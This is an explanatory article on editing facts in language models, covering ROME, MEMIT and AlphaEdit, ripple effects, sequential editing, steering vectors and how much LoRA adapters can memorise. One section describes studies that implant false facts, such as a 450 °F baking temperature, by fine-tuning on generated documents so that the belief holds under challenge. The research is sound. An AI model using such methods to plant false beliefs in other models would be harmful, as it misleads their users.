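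Whether an edit carries over to related facts also depends on how the model represents relations. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic networks of related facts. Some developed a bilinear structure, which roughly means that the model represents each relation as a matrix connecting two entities. Only in these models did an edit to one fact carry over to its reverse and to facts that follow from it.

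*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an update fitted to one key fails to activate on the reversed question even in masked diffusion language models. These models can fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence, so they don't have to predict each word from the ones before it. The paper's remedy is to install keys from both sides of the statement, much like Meng and colleagues' two edits.

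### Consequences and indirect descriptions

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. If Prince gains a new sibling, for instance, the answer to "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" may change as well. Cohen and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects. Their tests include the three below, with ROME's accuracy in GPT-2 XL averaged over recent, random and popular facts:

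- Facts that follow by logic, such as that the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling: 26.5%.
- Questions that go through the new answer, such as the sibling's profession: 37.9%.
- Questions that describe the subject without naming it, such as one about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince: 37.7%.

An edit can affect a question that describes its subject indirectly only if the model identifies the subject early enough for a vector close to the edited key to enter the edited layer. A score of 37.7% suggests that the edit sometimes reaches these questions, but Cohen and colleagues leave the mechanism for future work. Accuracy was much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting, when the question used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for "Prince".

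If the gate stayed closed, the model would give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 ROME failures for each model, and the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer or avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery". The edit therefore disturbed the model's answer in most of these failures. The disturbance was larger for popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts. ROME's accuracy on logical consequences in GPT-J was 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, compared with 53.8% for random facts.

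The value v* can lead the model to state some consequences of the new fact that were not part of the edit. After an edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But ROME's search for v* rewards only the new answer to the edited prompt, not its consequences.

Cohen and colleagues also tested models without changing their weights, by putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points in LLaMA (7 billion). These models could draw many of the new fact's consequences when it was stated in the prompt, but not when it was edited into the weights.

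### How deeply a model holds an edited fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether implanted facts behave like knowledge from a model's original training. They implanted 24 false facts one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a factual editor called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on documents that another language model had written as if the fact were true.

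*MobiEdit* (2025) describes AlphaEdit as a method based on ROME and MEMIT (a version of ROME for many facts) that adds a projection to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit does well on direct questions. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.5% of edited prompts after AlphaEdit edits. Slocum and colleagues tested it on a harder task. They described each false fact in several paragraphs, with background and implications, and turned every clause into a separate one-sentence edit.

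They then checked whether the model used the false fact without being asked about it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, for example, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without making the model consistent about the rest. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Models fine-tuned on documents usually used the fact and kept to it under pressure, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that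 stated it.

Part of AlphaEdit's difficulty comes from the key, which is the activation at the subject's last token and also reflects everything earlier in the sentence. A short subject such as "The amendment" doesn't identify which amendment the edit is about. A long one, such as "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment", produces a noisy key that depends on the wording around it. Writing more versions of each edit didn't consistently help.

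The variety of the training text seems to matter too. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of 40,000 varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. ROME uses even less varied text, since it finds v* from a single statement with different random beginnings.

Teaching a false fact through documents also takes far more training. Belief in the false facts typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Fine-tuning has its own kind of leakage, as the models sometimes mentioned the false fact when answering loosely related questions. Adding ordinary web text and starting each document with a special marker greatly reduced this leakage.

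Low rank doesn't explain why edited facts are shallow. Slocum and colleagues usually fine-tuned with rank-64 adapters. Rank-one adapters did much worse after one pass through the training documents but implanted the facts strongly after ten. Unlike a single ROME edit, these adapters may have changed many matrices, but each matrix still received only a rank-one update. Training fitted the vectors in these updates to thousands of documents, rather than to one key and one value as in ROME.

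## How many new facts can a single direction store?

One vector can hold a text of more than a thousand tokens, but the model reproduces that text whenever the vector is present. Storing facts that answer separate questions is harder because each subject needs its own answer. At a single layer, a rank-one update can exactly correct any number of facts that share one correction, but not facts that need unrelated corrections. Adapters with one write vector per matrix nevertheless store more unrelated items than they have write vectors, so the single-layer limit doesn't directly apply to a whole network.

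### A text in one vector

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make a frozen GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to raise the probability of the sentence's tokens. They then gave the model the vector and a start-of-text marker, and generated text by taking the most probable token at each step.

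Adding the vector at every position in layer 6 of 12 made the model reproduce sentences of up to 128 tokens perfectly. A bias could do the same, because the shift is constant. Later layers can combine the vector with the tokens written so far, so the same vector can produce a different next token at each step. Adding the vector just before the model computes its token scores failed almost completely, because there it pushes the model towards the same tokens at every step.

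The vector stored only part of the information needed to recover a real sentence, because GPT-2 could predict some of the text without it. GPT-2 recovered random tokens less well. Longer sentences needed larger vectors. When Subramani and colleagues reduced the number of adjustable values from 768 to 384, the average score for overlap with the target fell from 100 to 83.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, stored much longer texts in larger models. They placed one trained vector before the text as an extra input embedding, without changing any weights. Given this vector and the correct preceding tokens at each step, Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly in passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit was the same for fan fiction published after the model's training, so the model wasn't just recalling books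 it had already seen. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

The maximum length depends on how unpredictable the text is. For each model, the vector could remove a roughly fixed amount of uncertainty, about 4,900 bits on books and 4,500 on random words for Llama-3.1-8B. The model could reproduce a text that contained less than that, and when a text contained more, the vector still removed about the same amount. This may also explain why GPT-2 did worse on random tokens.

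The vectors hold much less than their size allows. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each could in principle specify about 1,931 tokens, but in Llama-3.2-1B it added only 426 correct tokens on average. More vectors held more text, and 16 were enough for 7,168 tokens in that model.

Saving such an input as the embedding of an unused token would turn it into a weight change. An embedding layer in effect multiplies a matrix by a vector that is 1 at the current token's entry and 0 elsewhere, so replacing one token's embedding is a rank-one update with a gate of exactly 1 on that token and 0 on all others. Storing a second text would require a second token with its own write vector.

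### Counting facts by rank

Suppose a layer receives the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for three invented people, and for each person it outputs scores for Paris, Rome and Oslo as the birthplace. All scores start at zero. The table shows the corrections needed to give all three people the same birthplace, and those needed to give each person a different one.

| Person | Same birthplace | Different birthplaces |
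|---|---|---|
| Ada | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Cora | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

By the rank condition, one direction is enough for the first set of facts. The write vector is (0, 2, 0), and the read vector (1, 1, 1) opens the gate fully for all three people. One direction could also cover a thousand people born in Rome if their keys were independent.

The second set needs a rank-three update, and the best rank-one update leaves two thirds of the squared error. If only the highest score matters, one write vector can still get two of the three facts right. With b = (1, 0, −1) for Paris, Rome and Oslo, a positive gate selects Paris for Ada and a negative gate selects Oslo for Cora, but no gate value scores Rome ahead of both other cities for Ben.

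Facts that share a new answer may need different corrections if their old answers differ, because an exact replacement also has to cancel each old answer. Often, though, the new answer only has to outscore the old ones. If Paris scores 1 for Ada and Oslo scores 1 for Cora, raising Rome's score from 0 to 2 makes Rome win for both.

A single direction can also let a model answer many questions about one subject if the model already knows the answers. For example, when Wang and colleagues attached a codename to a real city, the vector only had to identify the city.

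Two write vectors can support any number of different answers if the right answer only needs the highest score. Each answer j gets its own angle θⱼ, and its entries in the two write vectors are cos θⱼ and sin θⱼ. If the gates for a person whose answer is i are s cos θᵢ and s sin θᵢ, the score for answer j is s cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), which is highest when j = i. With three evenly spaced answers, the right one leads by 1.5s. With 100, it leads by only 0.002s, so a lead of 5 requires s to be about 2,500. The rule that n unrelated facts need n directions therefore applies to exact corrections. Fewer directions can be enough to put the right answer first, but the edits have to be larger or the lead smaller.

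### Solving for many facts together

Meng and colleagues extended ROME to many facts with MEMIT, which they introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Let the columns of K be the keys of the new facts and the columns of R the corrections they need. MEMIT chooses the update Δ that minimises the squared error on the new facts, ‖ΔK − R‖², plus a penalty for changing the outputs for ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C₀ + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, so

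Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys multiplied by a number λ. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* explains, λ sets how strongly the method protects old associations relative to the new ones.

The rank of Δ can be as high as the rank of R, so a thousand unrelated facts can use a thousand directions. MEMIT stores thousands of facts because it is not limited to one direction.

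For a single fact, the formula gives ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the earlier ROME example, q is 4.25 when λ = 1, so the gate on the edited subject is 0.81 instead of 1. MEMIT's edit is slightly weaker than ROME's but causes less disturbance elsewhere.

Solving for all the facts together matters when their keys overlap. Suppose two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and need the corrections r₁ and r₂. Suppose also that ordinary keys are spread evenly in all directions. If ROME makes the edits one at a time, the second edit's gate is 0.8 on the first key, and the second edit also has to cancel the 0.8r₁ that the first edit added at the second key. After both edits, the second key receives exactly r₂, but the first key receives 0.36r₁ + 0.8r₂ instead of r₁, so it has lost most of its own correction.

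A joint solution can avoid this with the read vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), each of which has a gate of 1 on its own key and 0 on the other. Both vectors are longer than before, so their mean squared gate on ordinary keys rises from 1 to 2.8. With many overlapping keys, a joint solution can keep the edits from interfering with one another but may have a larger effect on ordinary keys.

MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), it finds the vector that each fact needs, divides it among the chosen layers and solves the same least-squares problem in each one. In Llama 3 8B, for example, researchers usually edit layers 4 to 8. Every fact contributes to the change in every edited layer, so spreading reduces the size of each layer's change but not its rank.

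Meng and colleagues report that MEMIT scales to about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time. They also mixed two kinds of relation to test whether varied facts are harder to store together. Performance on the mix was close to the average for the two kinds edited separately.

### One edit after another

People often want to add facts as they come up, so they can't solve for all of them at once. ROME works poorly when facts are added this way. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* found that ROME's collapse after 25 edits in GPT-2 XL also happened in GPT-J. In the same test on GPT-J, MEMIT preserved all the new facts and left unrelated answers unchanged at every recorded checkpoint.

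MEMIT did less well when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, which kept the method from solving for overlapping keys together. Answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse with both MEMIT and ROME. MEMIT erased only about a third as many earlier facts as ROME, but more of its new edits failed. ROME's new edits all succeeded until the model broke down, so a method can store every new fact while erasing earlier ones.

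The edited weights also grow. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B over as many as 10,000 edits. The norm rose with every edit and reached more than ten times its original value with MEMIT, while the matrices in other layers stayed the same. Some growth is unavoidable when unrelated updates accumulate. For example, the sum of 100 perpendicular updates of equal norm has ten times the norm of a single update. An edit also has to be larger if it must cancel what earlier edits added at the same key.

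*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) found similar growth with ROME in GPT-2 XL and linked it to the model's loss of general ability. On this account, each edit adds some noise along with the new fact, and the noise moves the matrix away from the one the rest of the network was trained with.

### Restricting edits to unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this damage by restricting the read vectors. It finds the directions along which ordinary keys vary little and builds a matrix P that projects every key onto them. The method uses only updates of the form ΔP. If P sends all ordinary keys to zero, ΔP can't change their outputs, however large Δ is. A separate penalty protects the keys of earlier edits.

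In the ROME example, AlphaEdit might discard the first coordinate, where ordinary keys are large, and use the read vector (0, 1). The gate would then be 1 on the edited subject (1, 1) and 0 on the common input (1, 0), but it would also be 1 on the rare input (0, 1).

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection weakens an edit whose key lies mostly along the discarded directions. For example, if the key is (1, 0.1), only the 0.1 remains. A gate of 1 on this key would then need the read vector (0, 10), which gives a gate of 10 on the rare input. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, and with a penalty weight of 1, the gate on the edited key would be only 0.01.

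The guarantee also requires ordinary keys to have no component in the remaining directions, but in practice they have a small one. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much 2,000 AlphaEdit edits changed the outputs that Llama 3 8B was supposed to preserve. The change grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT. AlphaEdit does limit weight growth, to about twice the original norm in the experiments with up to 10,000 edits. But it combines a projection, a threshold for choosing directions and a penalty on the update's size, and *FisherEdit* (2026) questions which of the three is responsible for what AlphaEdit preserves.

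In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two of the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for edited subjects, and the percentage in which they did the reverse for neighbouring subjects.

| Model and prompts | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
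|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, edited subjects | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, neighbours | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J, edited subjects | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-J, neighbours | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |

After 2,000 edits, almost all the new facts remained, but answers about neighbours had already got worse. After 5,000, all four models in this test were about as likely to choose the old answer as the new one. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the models may have run out of unused directions.

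GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Each score covers all the edits made up to that point. To reach 97.8% at 10,000 edits, GPT-J must therefore have given the new answer for at least 95% of the first 5,000 facts. It is unclear how later edits could restore thousands of lost facts, which makes a fault in the 5,000-edit test more likely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

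The loss of general ability looks more convincing because it was gradual. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, mostly after the first 5,000. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL declined less, but they started with lower scores. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

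AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but succeeded on only 45% of edited prompts in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 2B normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which changes the added vector. The unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer 46% of the time, which suggests that the test didn't work on this model, where AlphaEdit also seemed to fail.

### Memorising arbitrary pairs

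Training can store facts without calculating keys and values. In *MoRA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how well LoRA does this by training LLaMA-2 7B on 10,000 pairs of identifiers to produce the second of each pair when given the first. Each identifier was 32 random hexadecimal digits, so the model could not use anything it already knew. The table shows the percentage of characters it got right during training.

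| Method | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 700 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 54.2 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 9.9 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 87.4 | 100 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that low-rank updates can use a model's existing knowledge but struggle to add more. However, the rank-8 adapter was still improving quickly at step 900, so the table shows slow learning and no clear limit. At two bits per parameter, the adapter could also hold about thirty times as much as the task required. The 10,000 answers contain at most 1.28 million bits, while a rank-8 adapter on every linear layer of this model has about 20 million parameters.

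MoRA learned faster than rank-8 LoRA with the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference. MoRA replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with one square matrix, so its update can have a much higher rank. But MoRA also trains its matrix directly, while LoRA trains two matrices and multiplies them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the higher rank or the different form helped.

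*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank didn't remove the gap, which the researchers attribute to training a product of two matrices. This could matter for Jiang and colleagues' results because they used batches of 1,000 pairs.

Thinking Machines also trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on general instruction and reasoning data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning, then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind first. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so an adapter that runs short of capacity doesn't stop learning. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, which could store about 6 million bits by the same estimate of two bits per parameter.

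### Bits per parameter

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained 704 bits of information. If an adapted model needs only 100 bits to encode a sequence, the adapter has stored the other 604. The table shows results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

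| Change to the model | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |

Parameter count explains most of the difference in total storage. A rank-16 adapter on all matrices has 16 times as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter on the same matrices and stores about 23 times as many bits. The rest of the difference comes from rank itself or from how well adapters of each rank train. Storage also depends on which matrices the adapter changes. Of the three adapters with about 37,000 parameters, the one with the highest rank stored the least because it changed only the attention matrices.

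Short training accounts for part of any shortfall in capacity. Measured capacities were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. The learning rate also matters. In the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attention adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate and nothing at a rate three times higher, so an adapter can appear to have no capacity when its training has failed.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on made-up phone books and on false statements from CounterFact. Accuracy fell as they added items, and it fell earlier at lower ranks. The largest lists in this test had 20,000 tokens, or at most about 340,000 bits. If a rank-two adapter covered every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, it would have room for more than thirty times that many bits, so its early failure would be a problem of training.

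Back and colleagues also found that low-rank adapters store the most per parameter, while Tan and colleagues, using a different measure, found the opposite. Back and colleagues counted how much an adapter could learn under a fixed training set-up before accuracy fell below a threshold, whereas Tan and colleagues trained for much longer and counted every bit. High-rank adapters may have extra capacity that ordinary training doesn't use. In support of this, *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that trained adapters often have a much lower stable rank than they could have, and suggests that training may be the cause.

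One way to use this capacity is to divide the facts among adapters. On a phone book of 64,000 tokens, several small adapters did better than one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, as long as the right one was active for each question. In a test on research papers where the system selected adapters automatically, wrong selections sometimes made it perform worse than a single adapter.

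### Reading several facts from one direction

Judged by parameter count alone, even a rank-one update to one matrix could store many facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, such an update to an MLP down-projection has 18,432 adjustable numbers. At two bits each, that is about 37,000 bits, enough to choose one of 1,000 answers for each of about 3,700 subjects. But a rank-one update can make only one of several unrelated corrections exactly at that layer. It could store thousands of facts only if later layers turned different amounts of the same write vector into different answers.

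A single direction can in principle store different facts about several people if later layers respond differently to different amounts of it. Suppose the gate g, which sets how much of the write vector is added, is 1 for Ada, 2 for Ben and 3 for Cora. If a later layer computes max(0, g − 1) − 2max(0, g − 2) + max(0, g − 3), the result is 1 for Ben and 0 for Ada and Cora, so it could raise the score for Rome for Ben alone. The later layers also receive each person's original activation, which helps to tell the people apart. But these layers are frozen, so training has to find a write vector that already produces a suitable response in them.

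Adapters on many layers store more items than they have write vectors. Tan and colleagues put rank-one adapters on all 168 linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the adapters stored 93% of the information in 1,600 random sequences, which is nearly nine sequences' worth per write vector. The model has to use the tokens so far to identify the sequence and predict the next token, so the task is closer to answering many separate questions than to reciting one text.

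The frozen layers don't need relevant knowledge for an adapter to store new facts. In the small model, a rank-16 adapter stored slightly more on a randomly initialised network than on a pretrained one, once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the token scores. For arbitrary facts, a deep network seems useful mainly as a general-purpose decoder.

Extra input vectors did much worse at storing many sequences. Tan and colleagues trained 190 of them to hold 64 sequences in the small model, and the vectors stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. Kuratov and colleagues' single vectors each stored one text, at about one bit per number. The models differ greatly in size, but we would expect this gap if selecting the right text is harder than storing it.

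The 168 adapters can also work together, so their average doesn't show what one of them could store alone. Part of their capacity may come from the nonlinear layers, and part may arise because the right token only has to be much more probable than the others. Training a single rank-one update on a growing list of random pairs, first in a middle layer and then in the last one, would help separate these explanations. Almost nothing after the last layer can decode the write vector, so the number of additional pairs stored in the middle layer would measure what the later layers contribute.
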